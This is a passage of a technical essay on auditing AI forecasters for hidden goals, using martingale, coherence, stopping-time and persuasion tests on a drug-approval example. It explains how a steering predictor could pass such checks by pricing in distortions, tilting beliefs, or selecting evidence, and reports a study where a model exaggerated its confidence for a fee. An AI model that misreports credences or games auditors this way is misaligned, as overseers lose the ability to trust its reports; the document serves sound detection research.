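A predictor can have these distortions and still give coherent answers on each day. After a bad trial, the predictor with the floor can give approval 0.6 and refusal 0.4, and adjust its other answers to match. Suppose the manufacturer's shares would rise with probability 0.8 after an approval and 0.1 after a refusal. An honest predictor, which gives approval 0.3, would give a rise 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The predictor with the floor would give it 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. In general, it can change the probabilities of approval and refusal and keep every probability conditional on either one. The result is still a probability distribution, so no check on that day's answers can find a contradiction. The one-sided predictor can adjust its other answers to match its 0.35 in the same way.

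The exaggerating predictor has to adjust more answers to stay coherent, because it distorts its report before the trial, when a tester can also ask about the trial. Suppose it gives a good trial a probability of 0.25 and reports its honest conditional credences, 0.7 if the trial is good and 0.3 if it isn't. These average to 0.4, which contradicts the 0.6 it reported. It could avoid this by raising the conditional credences to 0.9 and 0.5, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. Its answers before the trial would then be coherent, and so would its honest answers afterward.

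### Where the drift has to show

A short derivation shows how far a predictor can hide its drift this way. Let $q_i$ be the probability it gives today to trial result i, $c_i$ the credence in approval it states in advance for that result, and $r_i$ what it reports if that result arrives. Then

$$\sum_i q_i r_i - p_0 = \sum_i q_i (r_i - c_i) + \Big(\sum_i q_i c_i - p_0\Big).$$

The left side is the drift, calculated with the predictor's own probabilities. The first term on the right is the average gap between its later reports and what it stated in advance, and the term in brackets measures the incoherence in today's answers. If the drift is not zero, the two terms on the right cannot both be zero. The predictor can pass either comparison alone, but a tester who makes both will find at least one failure.

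In the floor example, if the predictor states its honest conditional credences of 0.7 after a good trial and 0.3 after a bad one, they average to today's 0.4, but it then reports 0.6 when a bad trial arrives. If it states 0.7 and 0.6 instead, its later reports match what it stated, but those numbers average to 0.625, which contradicts today's 0.4. The table gives the gap that each comparison would find, assuming that a quarter of trials actually succeed and that the predictor forecasts its own reports truthfully.

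| Predictor | Average of advance conditionals, minus current report | Self-forecast, minus current report | Later report, minus advance conditional | Average realised update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, states 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | +0.225 | +0.3 after a bad trial | +0.225 |
| Floor, states 0.7 and 0.6 | +0.225 | +0.225 | 0 | +0.225 |
| One-sided, states 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | +0.0375 | +0.05 after a bad trial | +0.0375 |
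| Exaggerates, states 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 after either result | −0.2 |
| Exaggerates, states 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Asking the predictor to forecast its own later report exposes every pattern in the table, but only if the predictor answers truthfully. A predictor trying to hide its floor would forecast an average report of 0.4. Its later reports would contradict that forecast, but a tester could not tell from the contradiction alone whether the predictor was hiding the floor or was poor at predicting its own reports.

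A tester can average realised updates without the predictor's cooperation, but the findings depend on how they summarise the updates. The regression that He and colleagues use, for example, would turn a floor of 0.6 into a negative slope. A drug that starts at 0.4 gains 0.225 on average, and one that starts at 0.8 and never comes near the floor gains nothing, so the slope between them is −0.225/0.4, or about −0.56. Since He and colleagues interpret positive slopes as entrenchment, this predictor would seem the reverse of entrenched, even though it does not accept bad news.

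### Comparing case by case

Averages can miss distortions that go in opposite directions. Suppose the predictor moves half as far as it should after either result, reporting 0.55 after a good trial and 0.35 after a bad one. Its expected later report is 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.4, which matches its current report, so it has no drift. But if it stated honest conditional credences in advance, a tester who checks each result separately will find that its report is 0.15 too low after a good trial and 0.05 too high after a bad one.

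Checking only the average can miss more distortions when there are more possible results. With ten possible trial results, the predictor could distort nine of its later reports and often choose the tenth to restore the average. Distortions can also cancel across questions. A predictor that added 0.1 to every later report about one manufacturer's drugs and subtracted 0.1 from every later report about a rival's would show no average drift over an equal number of each, even though it consistently favoured one company.

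Comparing case by case also needs much less data. The one-sided predictor's report rises by 0.3 a quarter of the time and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Its expected change of 0.0375 is small compared with the spread, so a tester would need results for about 65 independent drugs before that change was two standard errors from zero. If the predictor had stated in advance a probability of 0.3 conditional on a bad trial, a single bad trial would reveal the gap of 0.05, as long as the reports contained no noise and the predictor had learned nothing besides the trial result.

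### Distortions that pass

A predictor can pass all of these comparisons if it builds its later distortion into its report today. Suppose that the predictor with the floor reports 0.625 now, gives a good trial result a probability of 0.25, and says it will report 0.7 after a good result and 0.6 after a bad one. These answers are consistent with one another, its self-forecast averages to 0.625, and it later reports exactly what it said it would. If a quarter of trials succeed, its realised updates at the trial also average to zero. The distortion can be detected only by comparing its reports with the regulator's decisions. The regulator approves 40 per cent of the drugs the predictor first gave 0.625, and 30 per cent of those it gave 0.6 after a bad trial.

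A predictor can also pass by tilting its whole set of beliefs. Suppose it assigns a good trial a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25 and leaves its conditional credences at 0.7 and 0.3, so its probability of approval is 0.5. Like the honest predictor that misjudged how often trials succeed, it passes every own-expectation test, but its later reports average 0.4, a realised drift of −0.1. Trial results can therefore reveal the tilt before any regulator has ruled, but not whether it was deliberate.

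The one-sided predictor can also use this method. It keeps today's report at 0.4, states in advance that it will report 0.7 after a good trial and 0.35 otherwise, and assigns a good trial a probability of 1/7, so its expected future report is also 0.4. This method fails with a floor of 0.6, because no weighted average of 0.7 and 0.6 equals 0.4. The predictor would have to raise today's report too.

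Asking more questions of the same kind won't help. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why using a theorem of Bruno de Finetti: a set of stated probabilities avoids a guaranteed betting loss if and only if some probability distribution could have produced all of them. A model whose answers pass this check has therefore passed every test of rationality that those answers allow, but it may still be badly calibrated. The predictor that accounted for its floor and the one that tilted its beliefs each answer from a single probability distribution, so no set of bets at their stated probabilities would guarantee them a loss. But selling bets on approval at 62.5 cents, when 40 per cent of them pay a dollar, would still earn an average of 22.5 cents per bet.

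Andrews also suggests penalising incoherence during training. This would reward a model with a hidden goal for removing the contradictions that revealed the goal, whether or not the model became more honest. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without forecasting any better. For example, a model that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the check that averages conditional probabilities stated in advance.

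Forecasting contests can reward distorted forecasts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster that wants the best chance of finishing first should treat one election result as certain and base all its forecasts on it. Suppose the two candidates are equally likely to win, and an event has a probability of 0.7 if the first wins and 0.3 if the second does. The honest forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster betting on the first candidate would report about 0.7. The paper quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who had structured their answers to "maximize my probability of winning".

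A realised-update test could easily miss this gambler. Hundreds of questions about 2025 depend on a single election, so together they are closer to one observation than to hundreds, and half the time the gamble will have succeeded. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods in which different events matter. It also expresses doubt that the language models of the time were consistent enough to gamble this way.

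Whether a hidden goal would produce such consistent distortions matters for proposals to build AI systems that only predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that no preference about the effects of its answers influences them. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They also argue that such patterns should be rare among the predictors that training could start from, and that training would not directly reward them. Pricing in a floor seems to need coordination, since the current report, the conditional credences and the later reports all have to change together. Tilting may need much less, because if a model works out its answers from a common set of beliefs, one wrong belief about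 how often trials succeed will shift every forecast that depends on it and keep those forecasts consistent with one another.

### Models with a reason to exaggerate

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to steer its own later credences and then made these comparisons. In the closest work, *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that tells a user how confident it is of completing a task. The user then decides whether to hand the task over, and the agent earns a fee whenever the user does, even if the agent then fails. The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any gap between that chance and its reported confidence came from the incentive, not ignorance. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete.

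In a further experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game it was already overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.822 and an accuracy of 0.726. The incentive doubled the gap between the two, from 0.096 to 0.192. It also made the reports less informative. Average confidence was 0.285 higher on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong outside the game, but only 0.139 higher in the game.

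These results resemble the third pattern, exaggerating while a decision is pending. Arghal and colleagues did not follow the model's credence in one claim over time. The incentive also came from the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals a model might acquire in training. But asking the same question inside and outside the game is a useful way to compare case by case, because it changes the incentive but not the evidence.

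Their mathematical analysis also suggests why users may be slow to detect exaggeration from outcomes. A user who believes the agent is honest will attribute a failure to bad luck and trust the agent no less. The user also learns whether the agent would succeed only by handing over the task, so the agent's reports partly determine which outcomes anyone observes. The same could happen with drug forecasts if a manufacturer abandoned every drug that received a low forecast.

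*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training one model with reinforcement learning to persuade another by sending it messages. Any predictable change in belief would then appear in the receiver's credences, while the persuader's own forecasts could stay honest.

### The same numbers without a goal

A predictor with no preference about the drug could produce most of these patterns. Anchoring, where a predictor stays too close to its earlier estimate, produces the 0.55 and 0.35 in the example above. If the predictor anchors only when the news is bad, its forecasts look the same as the one-sided predictor's. Crowds can anchor even when their active members do not. Sempere and Lawsen point out that averaging new forecasts with old ones makes a community's prediction slow to move, and that some scoring systems encourage people to copy the community's forecast and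 then leave theirs unchanged. If half the members moved from 0.4 to 0.3 after a bad trial and the inactive half stayed at 0.4, the average would be 0.35.

Language models also tend to avoid extreme forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that, on questions that resolved "yes", models were usually less confident than prediction markets, even though the prompts included the market prices. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave forecasts near certainty, even when the market did. A tester might wrongly conclude that a model with this tendency was limiting its forecasts to serve a goal.

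Training can also create a floor on forecasts for purely technical reasons. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep their calculations stable. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 0.001, with a 1 per cent chance of evidence that would raise it to 0.1 and a 99 per cent chance that it should fall to zero. With the floor, the expected later report is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.002, which is twice the current report.

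In the same experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained one model under five scoring rules. All five reward honest probabilities, but the model's calibration still depended on the rule. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.043 under the logarithmic rule and 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 0.5. A realised-update test that ran until the questions resolved could detect this kind of error.

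Paleka and colleagues show in their paper on pitfalls that if some questions in the training data have the wrong recorded answer, a model can get a better logarithmic score by clamping its probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting them truthfully. Clamping can create drift because it changes only the extreme reports. A full correction for the mistakes does not create drift. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong at random, the best report for a claim with probability p is 0.05 + 0.9p. The drug predictor's current 0.4 then becomes 0.41, and its possible later probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.68 and 0.32. The expected later report is 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.41, the same as the current one.

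Rounding can look like exaggeration followed by correction. Suppose a predictor reports only multiples of 0.25, and its credence of 0.4 will move to 0.7 with probability 0.25 or to 0.3 with probability 0.75. It reports 0.5 now and will report either 0.75 or 0.25 later, so its expected later report is 0.375, a drift of −0.125. Rounding errors should mostly cancel over questions with varied starting credences, whereas a preference for approval would keep shifting reports in the same direction.

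Overreaction also produces corrections. In the drug example, a predictor that moved 50% further than it should would report 0.85 after a good trial and 0.25 after a bad one, and in either case would later have to move back. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) adapted an experiment on people for a language model. Each forecaster sees 40 past values of a random process and predicts the next ones. When the model raised its forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high, as people's forecasts were. The effect was strongest when shocks to the process died away quickly.

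Losing context can cause drift in either direction, as forgetting did for the spaghetti diner. A model that gave a drug a 0.4 chance of approval because of a safety warning might return to the usual approval rate for such drugs once the warning was no longer in its context. More context does not always help. When Yuan and colleagues gave models the whole sequence of news on a question instead of only the latest item, the models often treated small fluctuations as evidence and revised forecasts that human forecasters had left unchanged.

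Contradictions within one day's answers are also weak evidence of a goal. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts of stock returns, and found that irrelevant details in the question could increase incoherence tenfold. A difference between a model's internal estimates and its reports doesn't show that it is steering, either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), simple classifiers estimated probabilities from models' internal activations, and these estimates were much better calibrated than the models' stated probabilities, even for a model trained to forecast well.

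Asking about refusal as well as approval can separate some of these causes from a preference. After a bad trial, a predictor with a technical floor of 0.6 on every number would give 0.6 for approval and 0.7 for refusal, which add up to 1.3. A predictor that aimed to make people expect approval would give 0.6 and 0.4. Comparing responses to good and bad news can also help, because ordinary anchoring and overreaction shift the forecasts in opposite directions, while a preference for approval raises both. But an error can favour one side without a preference behind it. A model that had learned about drugs mainly from manufacturers' press releases might overestimate approval on every question, at every date and in every wording.

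## Steering that leaves the expected belief unchanged

A predictor can bring about a belief it prefers without misreporting anything. It can choose which evidence to collect, stop collecting once the evidence favors that belief, or influence the event it is forecasting. As long as it accounts for its own choices when it updates, its expected later credence still equals its current one. It will therefore pass every martingale test, and a tester has to examine the choices themselves to detect the steering.

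### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, and the judge will convict if he considers guilt at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

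The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It produces an incriminating result with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the judge's credence in guilt to 0.5, while any other result proves innocence.

| Investigation | Judge's later credence in guilt | Average | Convictions | Expected squared error |
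|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.21 |
| One that settles the matter | 1 (30% of cases) or 0 (70%) | 0.3 | 30% | 0 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.3 | 60% | 0.15 |

The prosecutor doubles the conviction rate, and half of the people convicted are innocent. The judge knows this but cannot do better by acquitting them, because acquittals would be wrong just as often.

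Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some choice of evidence can produce any distribution of later beliefs that averages to the prior. If the prosecutor wants the judge to reach a belief $\mu_s$ with probability $\tau_s$, the investigation should produce result s in state ω with probability

$$\pi(s \mid \omega) = \frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior. For an innocent defendant and an incriminating result, this gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7, as above. The martingale property is therefore the only limit that Bayesian updating places on what the prosecutor can do to the judge's beliefs.

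Because the expected belief is fixed, a prosecutor paid in proportion to the judge's credence would earn the same on average from every investigation, and so would gain nothing by choosing among them. Choosing evidence can raise the expected reward only if the reward is not linear in the credence, for example because someone acts once the credence passes a threshold. Suppose investors will buy shares in the drug's manufacturer if the approval forecast reaches 0.7. The trial in the running example takes the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 a quarter of the time. A trial designed to reach 0.7 as often as possible could do so with probability 0.4/0.7, or 57 per cent, if every other result sent the forecast to zero.

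Such steering can be detectable in the distribution of later credences, even though their average is right. In the best design for the prosecutor, the judge is just confident enough to convict when he convicts, and acquits only when certain of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features hold quite generally. A tester could therefore look for credences that bunch just above the levels at which people act.

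The tester could also compare the chosen investigation with those the predictor turned down. The prosecutor passed over one that would have removed all the judge's uncertainty. But a predictor can also steer with informative evidence. The trial designed to impress investors would cut the expected squared error of the approval forecast from 0.24 to 0.12, while the original trial would cut it only to 0.21. The comparison should therefore focus on whether a more informative option was available at a similar cost.

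If the judge did not know how the investigation worked, the steering would show up as drift in the judge's beliefs. A judge who thought the investigation never incriminated the innocent would become certain of guilt in 60 per cent of cases and certain of innocence in the rest, so their average credence in guilt would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The prosecutor knows how the investigation works, so their average credence would stay at 0.3. A test of an AI system that advises people should therefore track the users' beliefs as well as the system's.

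### Stopping at a convenient moment

A predictor that cannot design the evidence may still be able to choose when to stop collecting it. Suppose it starts at a credence p and keeps investigating until its credence reaches some higher level c. The optional sampling theorem implies that no such stopping rule changes the predictor's expected final credence, which remains p. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) explains the theorem through gambling. Someone who copies another gambler's fair bets and quits when they choose has still made a fair bet overall, provided the choice does not depend on foreseeing the future.

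The theorem also limits how often the predictor can succeed. Let $p_T$ be its credence when it stops, whether it has reached c or run out of evidence. Since a credence is never negative,

$$p = E[p_T] \ge c \cdot P(\text{reach } c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{reach } c) \le \frac{p}{c}.$$

A predictor that gives a claim probability 0.3 has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 0.9, since 0.3/0.9 is 1/3. To achieve that maximum, it must keep inquiring until it either reaches 0.9 or becomes certain that the claim is false. If it had to stop whenever its belief fell to 0.1, its chance would be at most one in four. The same bound applies to the prosecutor, whose conviction rate of 0.6 is 0.3 divided by 0.5, the belief needed to convict.

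Some stopping rules look biased but aren't. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who tosses it until heads are in the lead. The rule looks biased because heads are certain to take the lead eventually, but a narrow lead after many tosses is evidence that the coin is fair. Suppose the biased coin would land heads three times in four, and the person starts with a credence of 0.5 that the coin is biased. If the first toss is a head, their credence rises to 0.6 and they stop. If heads first take the lead on the fifth toss, their credence falls to about 0.46, and it falls further if the lead comes later.

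Testing against the bound can catch distortions that comparing first and last credences would miss. Suppose a predictor gives 100 unrelated claims a credence of 0.3, and 30 of them turn out to be true, so there is no drift from start to finish. If its credence reached 0.9 at some point on 50 of the claims, that is more than three standard errors above 33, the most the bound allows on average. At most 30 of those 50 claims can have come true, so the predictor was overconfident when it reached 0.9. This pattern could come from a predictor that exaggerated in the middle of an inquiry, while people were deciding what to do, or from one that simply overreacted to news.

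A credence that moves in jumps should cross a threshold less often than the bound allows. If a predictor's credence starts at 0.3 and lands at 0.95 on average when it first passes 0.9, it will pass 0.9 at most 0.3/0.95 of the time, or 31.6 per cent. *Information on trajectories* (2026) proves the corresponding result for fair-game processes that start at 1 and die away to zero, where the chance of crossing a level falls short of the bound by the average overshoot divided by the level. A tester who ignored jumps could miss some exaggeration.

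Aldous applied the idea to betting on the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, when many candidates seemed to rise and fall. If no candidate starts above a price of b per cent, the expected number who ever reach it is 100/b. A bettor could buy a contract on each candidate, at a price of b, when they reach that level. Exactly one contract pays 100, so for the bets to be fair, the average total cost must also be 100. Five candidates reached 20 per cent, as expected, and nine reached 16.6 per cent, compared with an expected six. Prices should also have fallen from 20 to 10 about eight times across all candidates, and did so seven times. The race therefore offered little evidence against the market, although a single election could not have provided much.

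An auditor may disagree with the predictor about how likely the claims were at the start. *When several bayesians agree* considers an onlooker who shares the investigator's statistical model but has a different prior. Here, a credence can rise from 0.3 to 0.9 only on evidence at least 21 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so no more than one in 21 false claims should ever produce such evidence, whatever the auditor's prior. An auditor who thought half the claims were true would expect at most 52 per cent of all the claims to reach 0.9, compared with the predictor's own limit of 33 per cent. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor can avoid this disagreement by counting how many of the false claims reached 0.9.

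A predictor that stops examining evidence when its credence reaches 0.9, and reports that credence honestly, will pass the crossing test. To detect this, a tester needs to know when the predictor stopped and what evidence remained. If it stops at 0.9 but continues at 0.1, the effort of examining more evidence is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, since the predictor is equally confident in both cases. The tester can also ask about the opposite claim. A predictor that stops whenever its answer is a high number will now stop when approval looks unlikely, while one that is steering people to expect approval will continue.

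The tester also has to know about every inquiry the predictor began. If the predictor reported only those that reached 0.9, each would show a rise from 0.3, and honest credences would appear to drift by 0.6.

### Fishing for reassurance

Salow's main question is whether a person who wants to think they are popular can arrange to receive reassuring evidence. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that someone who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid those by atheists. Salow argues that this cannot work for a rational person who knows what they are doing. They already expect a believer's book to contain arguments for God's existence, so they should become more confident only if the arguments are better than expected, and less confident if they are worse.

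The same reasoning applies if the person asks a loyal friend to tell them if they are popular and keep quiet otherwise. If their credence that they are popular starts at 0.5, good news raises it to 1, but silence lowers it to 0. Salow defines an inquiry as biased if the expected support for a claim afterwards is higher than the current support. An agent whose evidence satisfies reflection cannot set up such an inquiry.

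The result depends on people being able to tell what evidence they have. Salow describes a trick that would work if they could not. The friend paints a white wall red if the person is popular and shines a red light on it if they are not. Some philosophers think that seeing a red wall in good light gives conclusive evidence that it is red, but that someone who sees a white wall in red light cannot tell that they lack this evidence. On that view, the person becomes certain that they are popular if they are, and stays at 0.5 if they are not. Their expected credence is 0.75, the same as in the coin toss that Zollman and Dorst use.

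Adding a bird call would make the method raise the person's credence that they are popular in every case. If the person is popular, they get a red wall and a real bird. Otherwise the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to replace with an illusion, either the red light or a flute that sounds like a bird. An unpopular person can use the remaining real item to rule out one of the two ways of being unpopular, which raises their credence from 0.5 to 2/3. A popular person's credence rises to 1.

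Salow finds this absurd and concludes that people can always tell what evidence they have. Salow admits that someone could equally conclude that biased inquiry is possible.

In practice, a more ordinary failure seems more likely, in which a language model gives too little weight to how its evidence was selected, as people often do. It would then become too confident after a one-sided search, and its beliefs would drift. A more careful model could run the same search and allow for the one-sidedness, so that the steering would show only in its queries and the documents it opened.

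### Poor choices without a motive

Researchers can use search logs to find where an inquiry went wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional worlds, a search tool and, in some trials, a wrong hypothesis from the user. The hypothesis made GPT-5.6 Luna's searches 55.5 percentage points less likely to return any document supporting the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's searches returned such documents as often with the hypothesis as without it, but its accuracy still fell by 15.2 points. Haiku's problem therefore arose after the search, when it chose what to open or what to conclude.

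Nobody had given these models a reason to prefer the wrong answer, so a one-sided record of what a model opened is weak evidence that the model has a goal. The one-sidedness is also a poor target for correction, because some instructions led models to open more of the opposing evidence while their accuracy fell.

Choices of experiment raise the same difficulty. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models a fixed budget for finding good candidates, such as protein variants, from noisy measurements. Three spent most of it re-testing candidates they already had. The models re-tested less when they were given a list of untried candidates, so they had apparently been re-testing because they had trouble coming up with new ones, rather than to protect a favourite.

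A tester therefore needs some measure of what a good choice would have been. One is expected information gain, or how much a predictor should expect an experiment to reduce its uncertainty. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used it to choose biology experiments. A model they had trained to give accurate probabilities obtained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model. Since an ordinary model can choose so poorly, a shortfall alone is little evidence of steering. Steering would be a better explanation if the shortfall appeared only on certain topics, or if the poor choices consistently made one conclusion more likely to reach a threshold.

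### A credence that never moves

A predictor may prefer not to learn anything. Suppose investors will keep their shares as long as the approval forecast stays at 0.4 or above. The forecast is already 0.4, and a bad trial result would lower it to 0.3, so a predictor that wanted them to keep their shares would do best to avoid the trial. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that providing no information is optimal when the sender's payoff is a concave function of the belief, because the expected payoff from a spread of beliefs is then no higher than the payoff from their average.

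If the forecast never moves, its expected change is zero. Salow notes that the reflection equation holds trivially for an agent who is certain to learn nothing. The regression that He and colleagues use would also give a slope of zero. A forecast that never moves can also turn out to be perfectly calibrated once the regulator rules.

Accuracy scores may not expose such steering either. Igoe and colleagues asked models to judge biological hypotheses, half of which were true. A constant forecast of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did significantly better. But both models could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. Given a random true hypothesis and a random false one, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank the true one higher about 74 per cent of the time and Opus 5 about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which is all a constant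 forecast allows.

To detect a frozen credence, a tester can group the outcomes by the evidence that was available. In the drug example, 70 per cent of drugs with good trials win approval and 30 per cent of those with bad trials do, but the predictor gives both groups 0.4. The tester can also show the predictor a trial result and see whether it responds. This distinguishes a predictor that never looks for the evidence but updates normally when shown it from one that reads the evidence and ignores it. A record of the evidence the predictor chose not to read would also help tell them apart, especially if it read similar evidence about other companies' drugs.

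### Forecasting one's own influence

A predictor that acts on the world can still forecast the result accurately. Suppose lobbying the regulator would raise a drug's chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.6. If the predictor has already decided to lobby, its correct forecast is 0.6 both before and after lobbying. If it thinks there is an even chance it will lobby, its forecast should be 0.5 now and move to 0.6 or 0.4 once it decides. Neither case involves drift, and the forecasts will be calibrated. Salow's definition of biased inquiry excludes such cases. A person who takes up smoking has reason to expect lung cancer, but there is nothing wrong with how they investigated whether they will get it.

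A predictor may influence an outcome through the forecast itself. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely their startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and their reaction will affect the outcome. The chance of success becomes 0.1 if the system announces 0.1, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be accurate, though precariously. The system can honestly give any of these answers, so a preference among them can determine the startup's chance of success.

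Scoring the system for accuracy would not remove that freedom. If the system announces a self-fulfilling probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). This is 0.16 for an answer of 0.8 and 0.09 for either 0.1 or 0.9. The score therefore discourages answering 0.8 but does not favor probable success over probable failure.

Heitzig wants to remove the choice by having the system report the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct however a reader narrows it down. Under some simplifying assumptions, this set is the range between the probability if nobody received an answer and the value that repeated announcements and reactions would settle on. If the startup's chance without any answer were 0.3, the system would report a range from 0.1 to 0.3. That range leaves out 0.9, even though announcing 0.9 would make it true. Heitzig therefore offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling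 answer, but here its range would have to run at least from 0.1 to 0.9, which is of little use to the founder.

Another proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong situation to consider, because the founder is about to read the answer. The question still seems useful for an audit, since the gap between 0.3 and an announced 0.9 shows how much influence the system expects its answer to have.

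An experiment can measure that influence without relying on the system's account of it. A tester could block the lobbying for a random half of the drugs, or withhold a random half of the forecasts due to be published, and compare the outcomes of the two halves. If lobbying raises the approval rate from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected difference would be two standard errors from zero with about 50 drugs in each group.

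Influence alone does not show a preference, since any useful forecast may change what people do. To test for one, the tester would need to ask many questions that have more than one self-fulfilling answer, and to ask some of them about the opposite outcome. A system that always chose the highest self-fulfilling probability would answer 0.9 whether the founder asked about success or failure. A system that had a preference for startups succeeding would answer 0.9 when asked about success and 0.1 when asked about failure.

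## Tests on recorded human and market forecasts

Most records of past forecasts contain only the probabilities and the eventual outcomes. They don't include conditional credences collected in advance or logs of what the forecasters chose to read. Economists can still test such records by comparing how far the forecasts moved with how much their uncertainty fell, and by checking whether one revision predicts the next.

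### Movement should match learning

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that a rational forecaster who changes their mind a lot should, on average, also become more certain. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. Excess movement is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty, and it averages zero for a Bayesian whose prior is correct.

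The proof needs only the martingale property. For a single step from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the expected movement is

$$E[(p_1 - p_0)^2] = E[p_1^2] - 2p_0E[p_1] + p_0^2 = E[p_1^2] - p_0^2,$$

because $E[p_1] = p_0$. For the same reason, the expected reduction in uncertainty is

$$p_0(1-p_0) - E[p_1(1-p_1)] = p_0 - p_0^2 - E[p_1] + E[p_1^2] = E[p_1^2] - p_0^2.$$

In the drug example, the credence in approval goes from 0.4 to 0.7 a quarter of the time and to 0.3 otherwise, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03. Uncertainty falls by the same amount after either result, from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The regulator's decision then removes the remaining 0.21, so the total expected movement from today to the decision is 0.24, however many pieces of news arrive. A tester does not need a complete record, because expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty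 between any two dates.

If the martingale property fails, the excess movement in one step is still easy to calculate:

$$(p_1-p_0)^2 - \left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_1(1-p_1)\right] = (2p_0 - 1)(p_0 - p_1).$$

This is positive when a forecast moves towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away. Excess movement therefore measures a tendency to retreat towards maximum uncertainty. (The Martingale Score also relates each change to the starting credence, but with the opposite sign, so entrenchment gives a positive score and negative excess movement.)

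Excess movement can reveal swings that produce no average drift. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking a claim is 50 per cent likely, and each day hears from a new source that is right three times in four. They forget earlier sources, so they always report either 0.75 or 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin point out that such a forecaster is well calibrated, since claims given 0.75 come true 75 per cent of the time. Rises and falls also cancel over many questions. But after a report of 0.75, the next report averages about 0.56. Each day adds an expected movement of about 0.09, but uncertainty never falls.

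A single belief stream, the sequence of credences a predictor gives to one claim over time, is rarely enough to reject rationality. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a Bayesian's stream starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, its total movement (the sum of its squared changes) has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 2.69. A forecast would have to swing between 0.4 and 0.6 nearly 70 times to pass that level.

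Too little movement in one stream is even weaker evidence of steering than too much. For example, a politician might be sure to win unless they make a gaffe before the election. Each quiet day raises the chance of victory slightly, and a gaffe would cut it to zero. If the chance starts at 0.5, then half the time a rational forecast climbs to 1 in small steps, with hardly any movement. So a forecast that rises every day is not by itself a sign of steering.

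### Volunteers, a baseball model and a betting exchange

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large datasets. The last column of the table gives total movement divided by total uncertainty reduction, which should be 1.

| Source of the forecasts | Events | Probabilities recorded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| The statistical model of FanGraphs, a baseball website, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
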